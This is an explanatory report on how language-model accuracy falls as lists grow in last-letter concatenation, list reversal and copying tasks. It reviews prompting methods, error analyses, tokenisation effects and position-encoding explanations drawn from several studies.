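# How language-model accuracy falls as lists grow in letter concatenation and reversal tasks, and what this shows about reasoning

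## What are these list tasks, and what does a longer list add?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by producing a likely continuation. Researchers test these models with sets of questions called benchmarks. Most benchmarks get harder by requiring more knowledge or ingenuity, but in a few, the operation stays simple enough for a schoolchild and only the length of the list makes a question harder. Two such operations are joining the last letters of some words and writing a list backwards. Models that manage short lists often fail on longer ones, and researchers disagree about whether this failure shows a limit of reasoning or only the effect of repeating a small step many times.

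### The two tasks

In last-letter concatenation, the model joins the last letter of each word in a list, in order, into one string. For the list "garden, sound, valid, hotel", the letters are n, d, d and l, so the answer is "nddl". In list reversal, the model writes the words from last to first, so the answer for the same list is "hotel, valid, sound, garden".

The letter task comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), which used people's names, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Reversal tasks use many kinds of item. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) defines reversal on strings of symbols, where "c a b c a a b" becomes "b a a c b a c". In the reverse digit span task, which psychologists use with people, a participant memorises a row of digits and repeats it in reverse. *Simulating Human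 Memory with Language Models* (2026) includes this task in a benchmark for both people and models. The human and model versions are only loosely comparable, because a person has to hold the digits in memory, while a model answering an ordinary reversal question still has the whole list in its input.

The term "length reversal" has no settled definition. It could mean reversing a list whose length varies, or giving the lengths of the words in reverse order, which for the four words above would be 5, 5, 5, 6. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tests word length on its own, with "negotiate" as a question and 9 as its answer. Here "length reversal" has the first meaning, for which "list reversal" is a clearer name.

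### What changes when the list grows

This report calls the number of words, symbols or steps in one question its item count, n, so n is 4 for the four-word list. Benchmarks measure length in different units. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) counts digits for addition, characters for strings and nodes for mazes. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) defines length more generally, as the number of times an initial state changes on the way to the answer. In letter concatenation, the state is the string so far, which starts empty and changes once per word, to "n", "nd", "ndd" and then "nddl".

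Each extra word therefore adds one lookup and makes the answer longer, by a letter in one task and by a whole word in the other. It also adds another chance to skip an item or handle one twice. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, explain why it can be hard for a language model to keep its place. When copying a row of digits, a model can usually find the next digit by matching the last few it wrote against the input. That method fails when the digits are identical, because every position looks alike, so the model has to count or track its position instead. The string "nddl" has a small version of the same problem. Once the model has written a d, that letter alone doesn't show whether it came from "sound" or "valid", and so whether the next letter is d or l. Repeated last letters are more common in longer lists, and unavoidable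 in lists of more than 26 words.

Reversal has a further complication, because the distance between a word in the answer and its original varies within the same list. If the answer directly follows an input list of n words and only words are counted, each word in a plain copy comes n places after its original. In a reversal, the first word of the answer comes one place after its original, the next comes three places after, and the last comes 2n − 1 places after, so the largest gap grows with the list. For the four-word list, the gaps are 1, 3, 5 and 7.

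In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the possible mistakes in letter concatenation into five types. On the four-word list, the model might make them as follows: it recalls "garden" as "gardener"; it gives i as the last letter of "valid"; it finds all four letters but joins them as "ndl"; it stops after three words; or it continues to a nonexistent fifth word. Only the second mistake is in identifying a letter, while the others are in finding items, counting them and combining the results.

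The rule and the knowledge a solver needs stay the same as the list grows. For example, "hotel" ends in l whether it is the fourth word or the fortieth. Li and colleagues build their study on this separation between length and the other demands of the task. They add that the text usually stays short enough that a model's capacity for long input is not at issue. A list of forty common words is shorter than many emails. Length is only separated from the other demands if the words stay comparable, so a researcher who also brings in longer or rarer words is no longer changing length alone.

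Researchers can also change the rule and keep the same list. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) uses a variant that takes the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second, and so on, with a 0 wherever a word is too short. For example, "garden, sound, valid, hotel" becomes "gole". The list still has four items, but each lookup now needs the word's position as well as the word.

### Why researchers use such simple questions

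Length is a convenient control because it is a single number. Bueno, Lotufo and Nogueira (2024) point out that ordinary prose lacks such a control, since a question about a long article need not be harder than one about a short article. In the letter task from *MLissard*, their benchmark of repetitive tasks in six languages, the number of names ranges from 1 to 30 and the rest of the question can stay the same. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) adds that tasks such as copying, sorting and reversing allow exact control over length, which can reveal whether a model has learned a procedure that scales or has only memorised patterns that hold within a limited range.

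Answers are also easy to mark, because a few lines of code can work out the right answer for any list and compare it with the model's, with no human grader and no dispute over wording. The same code can write the questions. A vocabulary of 1,000 words yields a trillion different four-word lists, so a researcher can draw new ones for every test. New lists help avoid contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data and the model can score well by recall. *NPHardEval* (2023), a benchmark of harder algorithmic problems, replaces its questions every month with automatically generated ones.

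Generators can also supply training material. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 programs that write questions of adjustable difficulty and check the answers, for both training and testing models. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes word-sequence reversal among the tasks it takes from that library. A model may therefore have practised reversal thousands of times, even if it has never seen the words of a particular test list in that order.

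### Tokens, and the letters inside them

A human reader can see the last letter of "garden" on the page, but a language model receives the word as one or more tokens, the units it reads and writes. A tokeniser cuts text into these tokens before the model processes it, and each is often a whole word or a piece of one.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, describe a common tokenisation method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into one unit, and repeats. The tokeniser then applies the resulting ranked list of merges to new text. The ranking determines where the tokeniser splits the text. In their example, the string "abcd" becomes "a" and "bcd" if the merge of b with c ranks above the merge of c with d, and "ab" and "cd" if it ranks below. Frequent words usually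 end up as a single token.

The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a long row of numbers learned in training. This step does not directly supply the token's spelling, so standard models must infer it from indirect evidence. Sato and Sasano trace several sources of that evidence, including the merge rules and the tendency of words with related meanings to share strings of letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes adding spelling directly by averaging the usual embedding with a second one computed from the token's bytes, which for English words means its letters.

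Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested how much of a token's spelling its embedding contains. They trained small classifiers to identify a token's first five letters from its embedding alone, in four models of about seven billion parameters. For three of the models, the classifiers recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time and did worse at each later position. The models could still spell most tokens when asked, because their later layers rebuilt the missing letters. So a model can often work out the last letter of a word, but this takes further processing and is harder than recovering the first letter.

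Some words avoid this problem. If a tokeniser splits "tokens" into "token" and "s", the last letter is its own token, so Hiraoka and Inui left such words out of their tests. How hard it is to find a letter therefore depends partly on how the tokeniser splits the word. List reversal mostly avoids the problem because a model can move whole words without knowing how to spell them, though reversing the letters within a word does require spelling. When the two tasks give different results for the same number of items, the spelling step is one of the first possible causes to check.

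### How researchers put the question

A researcher can state the rule and ask for the answer, or can first show the model solved examples. An in-context example is a solved question placed in the prompt before the test question, such as a different list of words followed by their last letters. The examples don't change the model's stored parameters, so they affect its answers only while they remain in its input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, used 100 in-context examples to test whether a model could learn unfamiliar manipulations of letters. Bueno and colleagues used four for letter concatenation, all from the shortest range of lists. Here, an example is in-distribution if its list has the same number of items as the one in the test question, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

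A chain of thought is a set of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For the four-word list, it might read, "The last letter of 'garden' is n, the last letter of 'sound' is d, the last letter of 'valid' is d, the last letter of 'hotel' is l, so the answer is 'nddl'." Wei and colleagues elicited such steps by including them in the in-context examples, and argued that the method lets a model spend more computation on problems that need more steps. In a list task, writing the steps also turns each letter into a visible token that the model no longer has to extract from a word, and it records how far down the list the model has got. The model must still join the letters, which is a small copying task of the same length as the list.

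Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, with or without examples. This chain can include checking and backtracking, which plain step-by-step reasoning lacks. Li and colleagues mostly studied the plain kind. One of their four models, Qwen3-8B, has both modes, but they ran it in the plain one. A model with both modes can score differently on the same lists, so a reported score means little unless the reader knows which mode produced it.

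### How researchers score the answer

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions whose whole answer is correct. If a model answers "nddt" instead of "nddl", it scores nothing, just as it would for random letters. Bueno and colleagues use this as their main measure, and it is the usual choice for list tasks. The transition point is the item count at which exact-match accuracy drops below some threshold, commonly 50%.

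Per-item accuracy is the chance of handling one item correctly. It can be measured by comparing answers position by position, so if the correct answer is "nddl", "nddt" scores three out of four. This works badly when a model drops a letter. The answer "ndl" omits only one d, but it scores two out of four because only its first two letters are in the right positions. Hiraoka and Inui report both per-letter and whole-token accuracy for spelling, and the two can differ widely. Their weakest model, Amber-6.7B, got each of the first five letters right more than 70% of the time but spelled only 58.86% of tokens entirely correctly.

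The other way is to work backwards from exact-match accuracy. Suppose a model handles each item correctly with probability p, and an error on one item has no bearing on the next. Its exact-match accuracy A on lists of n items is then

A = pⁿ, and so p = A^(1/n).

With p at 98%, such a model would get about 92% of four-word lists entirely right and about 55% of thirty-word lists. A constant p is a strong assumption. Li and colleagues use a more general form, in which the probability of a fully correct response is the product of a separate probability for each step, given the question and all earlier steps, and one more for stating the final answer. The nth root of that product is a kind of average over the steps, and it does not show where in the list the errors fall. A model that errs evenly throughout the list can have the same inferred per-item accuracy as one that handles twenty words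 correctly and then loses track of its position in the list.

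## How does accuracy on letter concatenation fall as words are added?

The first measurements used very short lists. Wei and colleagues gave their models worked examples with two-word names, then tested them on names of two, three and four words. They drew the names at random from the thousand most common first names and surnames in census data, and joined several to make the longer ones. They used last letters because first letters were too easy. In a quick trial, GPT-3 correctly joined the first letters of nine out of ten common names without writing any steps.

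Last-letter concatenation was much harder. When the examples showed only answers, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 7.6% of two-word names right and none of the longer ones. When the examples also showed a chain of thought, it scored about 99% at two words, 94.8% at three and 63.0% at four. The 62-billion-parameter version scored about 85%, 59.6% and 13.4% at the same lengths. The 8-billion-parameter version, the smallest, got fewer than a fifth of the two-word names right and almost none of the longer ones. The gap between the two larger versions grew from about 14 points at two words to about 50 at four, so a test with only two-word names would have missed most of the difference.

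Wei and colleagues present the scores on longer names as evidence of length generalisation, since the models had seen worked examples only of two-word names. That is fair for PaLM 540B, although two extra words still lowered its accuracy by 36 points. But only the two-word tests were in-distribution, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding words from the effect of moving further from the examples. Most of the later measurements have the same problem.

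Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered, using two-word names and another Google model, LaMDA 137B. The model scored 77.5% with a normal chain of thought and 5.8% with answers alone. Replacing the steps with a row of dots gave 7.2%, and placing the steps after the answer gave zero. So the model needed the letters written out before it answered, and extra text alone did not help. The wording of the steps had a smaller effect. When two other people wrote the chains of thought, the scores were 76.0% and 68.1%. A gap of several points between two studies may therefore come only from how the examples were worded.

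### From four words to twelve

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested longer lists in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 500 lists of each length by drawing words at random from 9,694 common English words. Their main model was code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Every test list was longer than the two solved examples in the prompt, which were "think, machine" (giving "ke") and "think, machine, learning" (giving "keg").

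"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" compared three ways of writing the examples in the prompt. Standard prompting gave only the answers, and chain-of-thought prompting added the steps. Least-to-most prompting, which the paper introduced, breaks a long list into a series of shorter ones.

In one published example, the model first splits the list "worm, jackson, widow, car" into sublists that grow by one word: "worm, jackson", then "worm, jackson, widow", then the whole list. A program then sends the sublists back to the model one at a time, along with the model's earlier answers. For the first sublist, the model finds m and n and writes "mn". For the second, it restates that "worm, jackson" gives "mn" and adds the w of "widow" to get "mnw". For the third, it adds the r of "car" to get "mnwr". A twelve-word list takes eleven of these requests after the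 split.

Exact-match accuracy for the three methods was as follows:

| Words in the list | Standard | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

As lists grew from four words to twelve, accuracy fell by 52 points with chain-of-thought prompting and by 20 points with least-to-most prompting. Each length had 500 lists, so chance in the choice of lists could shift each accuracy figure by at most about four points, which is too little to explain either decline or the gap between the two methods.

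The answers behind the zero scores under standard prompting were far from correct. For one six-word list, the model answered "nicholas", a word from the list, and for a twelve-word list beginning with "hope", it answered "hope". When the examples in its prompt showed only answers, the model seems not to have been concatenating letters at all.

Least-to-most prompts are longer than the matching chain-of-thought prompts because they also show how to split a list. Zhou and colleagues therefore added more examples to the chain-of-thought prompt to see if it would match least-to-most accuracy. With eight examples, all of two or three words, the chain-of-thought prompt was 573 tokens long, and its accuracy at twelve words rose to 38.4%. Least-to-most prompting reached 74.0% with 123 tokens.

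The two methods differ in more than prompt length. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model has to work through the list unaided and then join up to twelve letters at once. With least-to-most prompting, the program supplies each sublist in turn, and the model only has to find one new letter and add it to a string it already has. This removes some of the work that a longer list adds. Least-to-most prompting also depends on the task being easy to split, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Their model split lists of up to twelve words without error, but on school mathematics problems, where the main difficulty is finding the right split, a version of the method raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

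Zhou and colleagues also ran two other models from the same family, this time with four examples in the prompt. With chain of thought, text-davinci-002 scored 87% at four words, close to code-davinci-002's 88.6%, but at twelve words it scored only 14%, against 37.4%. The text-davinci-002 figures come from only 100 lists per length, but a 23-point gap is too large for the small sample to explain. Zhou and colleagues infer that code-davinci-002 was better at repeating a procedure. The older code-davinci-001 scored 13% at four words and zero from eight words on. As with the two PaLM models, accuracy on short lists was a poor guide to accuracy on long ones.

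### What went wrong in the failed lists

Zhou and colleagues then read 80 failures of least-to-most prompting, 20 for each combination of list length (four or twelve words) and prompt size (two or four examples). Some answers contained more than one mistake. They counted 73 mistakes in joining the letters and only six in identifying a last letter. Of the joining mistakes, 50 dropped a letter, 18 added one and five put letters in the wrong order.

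For "gratified, contract, fortitude, blew", the model had "dte" and correctly found the w, but left it out when joining the two. For "hollow, supplies, function, gorgeous", it joined "wsn" and "s" as "wsnss". Another eight mistakes came from following the wrong one of the two example patterns. Given "upper, unexpectedly", the model treated "upper" as a sublist it had already solved, gave its output as "er", and kept the extra e in its final answer. Seven of these eight mistakes occurred on four-word lists with the shorter prompt, and none occurred with four examples, so they have little to do with list length.

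The count covers only least-to-most prompting. Zhou and colleagues also print five failures under chain-of-thought prompting, and in all five the model named each word's last letter correctly but joined the letters wrongly. In one, it listed n, e, s and n and then wrote "ness", a common English word ending. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but like the count, they show that the model could find the letters and lost accuracy when it joined them into a single string.

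### Up to thirty names

The lists in *MLissard* are longer still. Bueno and colleagues grouped them into four bands by length and asked 75 questions per band in each language: English, German, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. They did not use chain-of-thought prompting, and their prompts showed only short lists. Averaged over the six languages, a 2023 version of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored as follows:

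| Names in the list | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 100% | 95% |
| 8–15 | 85.8% | 48.6% |
| 15–22 | 60% | 0.4% |
| 22–30 | 16% | 0% |

Accuracy fell at much longer list lengths than it had in 2022. Without a chain of thought, code-davinci-002 could not handle four words, while GPT-4 was right on most lists of 8 to 15 names. One test used names and the other dictionary words, but that can hardly explain a difference this large. Llama-3.1-405B's results again show that accuracy on short lists is a poor guide to accuracy on longer ones. It was five points behind GPT-4 in the first band and 60 points behind in the third, where its 0.4% is about two correct answers out of 450.

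The averages hide large differences between languages. In the band from 15 to 22 names, German, Portuguese and Spanish were 42.6 points ahead of Russian. But Russian was 42.5 points ahead of Portuguese in another *MLissard* task, repeating text, so it was not harder for the models in general. English was only average at letter concatenation. Bueno and colleagues offer no firm explanation, but the cause could be the names themselves or how the tokeniser splits them.

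They also tried keeping the instruction in the test language while giving four examples, each in a different language. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on the letter task by 17 points, averaged over all bands, the largest gain in any of their four tasks. An accuracy curve therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and GPT-4's accuracy might have declined at a different length with another prompt.

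OpenAI, Google and Meta have since replaced every model in these results, so the scores don't directly measure what current systems can do.

### Recent results, and a gap

The most recent figures for letter concatenation come from Li and colleagues, who tested small open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. They made lists of two to ten words and report accuracy for two of those lengths. Their examples showed the models a chain of thought that restates the string so far after every word. Least-to-most prompting does much the same, but here the whole chain of thought is in a single answer, and no outside program tracks the model's progress.

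| Model | 6 words | 10 words | Joining errors, as a share of all errors at 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 2.0% | 52.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.1% | 20.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 53.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 81.0% | 59.0% | 97.6% |

All four models did worse on the longer lists, but the exact size of each drop is uncertain because the two accuracy columns come from separate sets of results. The six-word figures average three runs of 100 lists and leave out a few invalid responses, such as answers with no steps. The mistakes resemble those of 2022, in that joining errors made up at least half of every model's mistakes and nearly all of them for the two best models. Li and colleagues trace errors of this kind to particular components inside the models.

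Size does not explain how the models rank. Qwen2.5-7B is almost as large as LLaMA3-8B, yet it scored 69 points lower at six words. It is not weaker at every task, since in the same study it solved 43% of a set of long multiplications on which LLaMA3-8B solved none. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with a mild repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to write tokens that have already appeared. Letter concatenation requires writing the same letters repeatedly, so the penalty could easily cause dropped letters, but the study did not test this. All four models scored below their usual level on letter concatenation under a comparison method with a stronger penalty, but that method also altered the choice of tokens in other ways. The 2% at ten words is best treated as the score of one model under one configuration.

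There appear to be no published scores on letter concatenation at 30 words or more for the large reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Li and colleagues tested one small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but on three other tasks.

The closest evidence on stronger models comes from simpler operations. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on sequences whose last token was a query about the rest. All three models scored above 88% at length 32 and above 65% at length 100 in the letter version of the task, but below 50% and below 10% in the number version. A single lookup is only one part of letter concatenation, and the earlier error counts suggest that models failed at another part. Joining the letters is more like copying, and *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that every model's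 accuracy fell as its input grew, in tests that included lists of 200 to 500 items. Current models may well join the last letters of 30 words without trouble and fail on longer lists, but the length at which they would start to fail is not known.

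## How does accuracy on reversing and copying fall with length?

Most of the known mistakes in letter concatenation came from joining the letters, which is largely copying. Copying or reversing a whole list tests this more directly because the model doesn't have to extract letters. It only has to find the right item at each step and write it down.

Copying and reversing differ in the distance between each word of the answer and the same word in the original list. In a copy, this distance is the same for every word and depends only on the length of the list. In a reversal, it grows by two places with each word of the answer, so longer lists involve distances that never occur in shorter ones. Training on lists of up to five words covers reversal distances of up to 9 places, but a six-word list also requires a distance of 11.

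A model can avoid measuring these gaps by locating its last output word in the input. To copy, it then writes the word after that one, whereas to reverse, it would have to write the word before. Phrases that recur in ordinary text nearly always keep the same word order, so models get far more practice at retrieving the next word than the previous one, and this may be part of why reversal is harder.

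### Early tests on GPT-3 and smaller models

Qian and colleagues compared reversing and copying in 2022. They gave GPT-3 four examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned two much smaller models, T5 and DeBERTa, by training them further on the task itself. For reversal, the training lists had one to five common nouns and the test lists had up to 30. GPT-3 did poorly at reversing more than about 20 items, although it copied rows of up to 80 random digits almost perfectly. The comparison is rough because one task used nouns and the other digits, but the gap is wide. T5 and DeBERTa also did badly on lists longer than those in their training, and tended to write out only part of the list.

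Copying was much less reliable when the digits repeated. T5, fine-tuned on random numbers of up to five digits, copied seven-digit random numbers almost perfectly, but it correctly copied only 78% of five-digit numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 22222. GPT-3 began to fail at about 30 repeated digits. Qian and colleagues also trained T5 on rows of up to 80 repeated digits. It still made mistakes on long rows within that range, so unfamiliar length was only part of the problem.

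One of several remedies they then tried was to label each item, so that "2 2 2" became "A 2 B 2 C 2". With labels, T5 copied every repeated number of up to five digits correctly and did better on longer ones. Labels did little to improve the reversal of longer lists. This may be partly because the copied answers included the labels, which gave the model a running record of its place, while the reversed answers left them out.

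Written steps did not help much with longer reversals either. In these demonstrations, the model first labelled the items ("A is bike. B is cat. C is pen."), then listed the labelled items in reverse order, and finally gave the answer.

Only one method, which Qian and colleagues call a tutor, reached 100% on reversals of up to 30 items. The model writes a series of actions rather than the list itself: move a cursor one item to the left, check whether the list has ended, and copy the item under the cursor. Fifteen examples of up to five items were enough. But the cursor tracks the position in the list, so the model only has to repeat this short cycle until the check shows that the list has ended. Like least-to-most prompting, the tutor removes much of the work that a longer list adds.

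### Copying in current models

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* reports tests from June 2026 on five commercial models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. In one task, the models copied strings that used only two distinct symbols and were 128 to 4,095 symbols long. There were 50 strings in each of five length bands.

The strings were either lopsided or recursive. Lopsided strings were 95% one letter and 5% another, in random order. Each step in building a recursive string repeated the string so far, with a random symbol between the two copies, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. Both kinds contained many repeated stretches.

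The other task was closer to everyday use. The models received 200, 300, 400 or 500 comma-separated numbers and had to rewrite them as a Python list, again with 50 samples at each length. The numbers imitated readings from simple physical systems, such as a pendulum, and each list repeated a cycle of 2 to 10 values.

All the models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, though all were well within the length the models can accept. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, often to well below 50%. With 50 samples, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so small differences between neighbouring lengths could be due to chance, but the decline appeared in every model.

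These results mostly come from models copying with little or no written reasoning. Gemini ran at a low reasoning setting, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off. The researchers also chose repetitive inputs, so the scores do not measure how often the models would miscopy an ordinary shopping list or address book.

A further experiment varied repetition while keeping every string at 1,000 symbols. The researchers built each string by repeating a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols, then changed each symbol with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. With a four-symbol block, a 2% chance of change leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, and a 25% chance leaves about 32%. At every block length, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks stayed intact, even though the more regular strings contain less information.

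Copying can also fail when the items have almost nothing in common. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to copy numbers with about 28 random digits each into a short program. They ran two batches, with 100 attempts per model at each length. On lists of 100 numbers, 44% of attempts in one batch and 39% in the other included every number correctly. No attempt included every number correctly on lists of 300 or 500.

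A limit on output length could explain much of this apparent total collapse. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers on every attempt. Its best attempts on the longer lists contained 269 of 300 numbers and 271 of 500. A model that was only becoming less accurate would be unlikely to stop at almost the same count in both cases. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the software cut the answers short. The results at 100 numbers are also odd. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters copied the whole list in 94.5% of attempts, while a Mistral model with 123 billion never did. The way the researchers ran each model may have affected the results as much as the model's ability to copy.

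### How repetition can mislead a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. Each time a transformer writes a token, attention scores every earlier token and draws information mainly from those with the highest scores. To copy correctly, the model must give the highest score to the right token in the input.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* describes two ways a model can find the next token to copy. A position-based method works out the next token's position, such as 40th, and retrieves the token at that position in the input. A context-based method finds where the last few tokens of the answer appear in the input and copies the token that follows them.

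Context matching works well on varied text but badly on repetitive text. Suppose the input is 01100111 and the model has just written 011. That sequence occurs twice in the input, followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second, so matching three symbols doesn't determine the next one. A longer match would help here, but in a highly repetitive string even long sequences recur.

The paper conjectures that language models use an unreliable mixture of both methods. Some of the support is mathematical. A transformer with a single layer of attention and a standard way of encoding position can't copy every two-symbol string of up to five symbols. With two layers, some settings copy much longer strings correctly. Large models have dozens of layers, so their design doesn't rule out position-based copying at these lengths. The more likely cause of their errors is that training leads them to a different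 method.

More support comes from small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on strings of 1 to 100 symbols. Models trained on evenly random strings copied new strings of that kind perfectly but did poorly on lopsided ones, as expected if they were matching context. Models trained on lopsided strings copied every kind almost perfectly up to 100 symbols, but those with standard position encodings failed on longer strings.

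The researchers also examined where one small model's attention went when it made a mistake. Some went to the marker tokens around the input, which could serve as fixed points for working out a position, and some followed matching sequences. In the last layer, wrong tokens near the right one received high scores at regular intervals. On strings longer than those in training, the attention to the marker tokens broke down. The mixture of position and matching therefore accounts for both problems in the small model, since the position signal fails at new lengths and matching fails on repeated text.

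The evidence is less direct for the commercial models, which have the same two weaknesses, because nobody outside the companies can inspect their attention in this way. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) adds some independent support. In its tests of copying passages of close to 500 tokens, the only pattern in the errors was that they began at repeated tokens that do not identify a unique place in the text.

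### A two-dimensional remedy

Most large models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE). It rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on the token's position, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between two tokens. This suits tasks in which the token the model needs is always the same distance away, but in copying that distance depends on the length of the list.

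*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* proposes 2D-RoPE, which arranges text in a grid. Each line break starts a new row, and each token has a row and a column number. Half of the rotations encode the row and the other half encode the column. If the input is on one line and the copy is on the next, each copied token sits directly below its original, or at a fixed offset if a few words come first, whether the list has 4 items or 400.

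With the method, small models trained only to copy strings of up to 100 symbols could copy far longer ones. One-layer models copied perfectly at up to about 1,000 times the training length, and 12-layer models at up to 100 times.

The researchers then trained ordinary language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on lopsided strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The largest models scored as follows on new lopsided strings:

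| String length | Standard RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2K | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4K | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8K | 0% | 61.8% |

2D-RoPE did not appear to reduce accuracy elsewhere. On a set of common-sense questions, the 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8% and the standard one 45.9%. But the benefit was smaller in smaller models. A 2D-RoPE model with 730 million parameters, trained on an amount of web text proportionate to its size, scored 12.8% at 4K and zero at 8K. Training a model of that size on almost seven times as much text raised those scores to 72.8% and 15.8%.

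The results for recursive strings are harder to trust, because the paper gives conflicting figures. At 8K, the largest 2D-RoPE model scores 87.3% in the main results and 1.8% in the appendix, apparently with the same training settings.

These models also can't be fairly compared directly with GPT-5.5 or Gemini, because the researchers fine-tuned their own models to copy. They also fine-tuned one existing model, Qwen3-8B, on the same lopsided strings, and it still failed. This suggests that fine-tuning on such strings is not enough by itself, but the researchers tested only one existing model with one training method.

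The grid also depends on line breaks. When the researchers separated input and output with an asterisk instead, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage on longer strings. A variant that learns where rows begin kept the advantage, though only in small-scale tests. The experiments did not include reversal, and the grid might not help with it, because the distance or direction to the source word still changes at every step. In a reversed four-word list, the first word of the answer comes from three columns to the right, the second from one column to the right, the third from one column to the left, and the fourth from three columns to the left.

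### Looking up an item by position or by content

Copying mixes lookup by position with lookup by matching, and *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* tests them separately. In its number task, the last token is a number, and the model counts back that many places. For "k m t r 3", the answer is m. In its letter task, the last token is a pair of characters, and the model finds the earlier token that begins with the pair's second character, wherever that token is. For "k4 m7 t2 r9 xm", the answer is m7.

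Each prompt explained the rule and gave three worked examples, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was as follows:

| Length | GPT-5.4, number | GPT-5.4, letter | GPT-5.5, number | GPT-5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | 96% | 55% | 87% | 40% | 92% |
| 32 | 45% | 99% | 23% | 96% | 15% | 88% |
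| 100 | 8% | 85% | 7% | 66% | 6% | 86% |
| 300 | 6% | 40% | 4% | 50% | 5% | 80% |

By length 300, all three models did little better on the number task than random guessing among 26 letters. Accuracy on the letter task also fell, but only at much greater lengths. The newer GPT-5.5 did much worse than GPT-5.4 on short number sequences, so a more recent model is not necessarily better at counting positions without reasoning.

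The choice of models somewhat favours the letter task. The researchers kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16, which excluded DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and GPT-4.1, but set no minimum for the number task. They also excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which wrote out reasoning on longer sequences when told to give only the answer. But this can't explain why GPT-5.4 starts at 98% on the number task and drops to 8%.

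The paper's explanation concerns attention heads, the units within each layer that score earlier tokens. A positional head attends to certain places regardless of which tokens are there, and a symbolic head attends to certain tokens wherever they are. For a head to pick out one token, that token's score must be clearly higher than the next best. In a simple one-layer model that the researchers designed for the number task, the margin on a sequence of length n can be no more than

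2π²/n².

Doubling the length therefore cuts this ceiling to a quarter. In the matching design for the letter task, the ceiling depends on how strongly the model encodes position, and it need not shrink with length if the model doesn't encode position.

These limits apply to the two designs, not to transformers in general, but a small trained model followed the same pattern. After training on short sequences, its accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% at lengths up to 850, about 53 times its training length. On the number task, it could barely handle longer sequences. The commercial models' scores also fit the pattern, but the scores alone can't show that these models use the same mechanism.

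### Reversal in newer models

There appear to be no published scores for the strongest models of 2026 on reversing whole lists. The most direct recent result comes from *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, which tested Meta's Llama-3 models on lists of commits, the recorded changes to a piece of software. The models copied a list almost perfectly but were less accurate at reversing it.

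In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for the nth item from the start or the end of lists of 5, 10 or 20 items. With 20 letters and no reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B found 83.9% of items when counting from the start and only 16.1% when counting from the end. It could state the length of the lists without error, so it was not simply losing count. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list 27% of the time.

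Zhang and colleagues speculate that models tag each item with its position from the start as they process it, so counting from the end would require subtracting one position from another, which may be hard for transformers.

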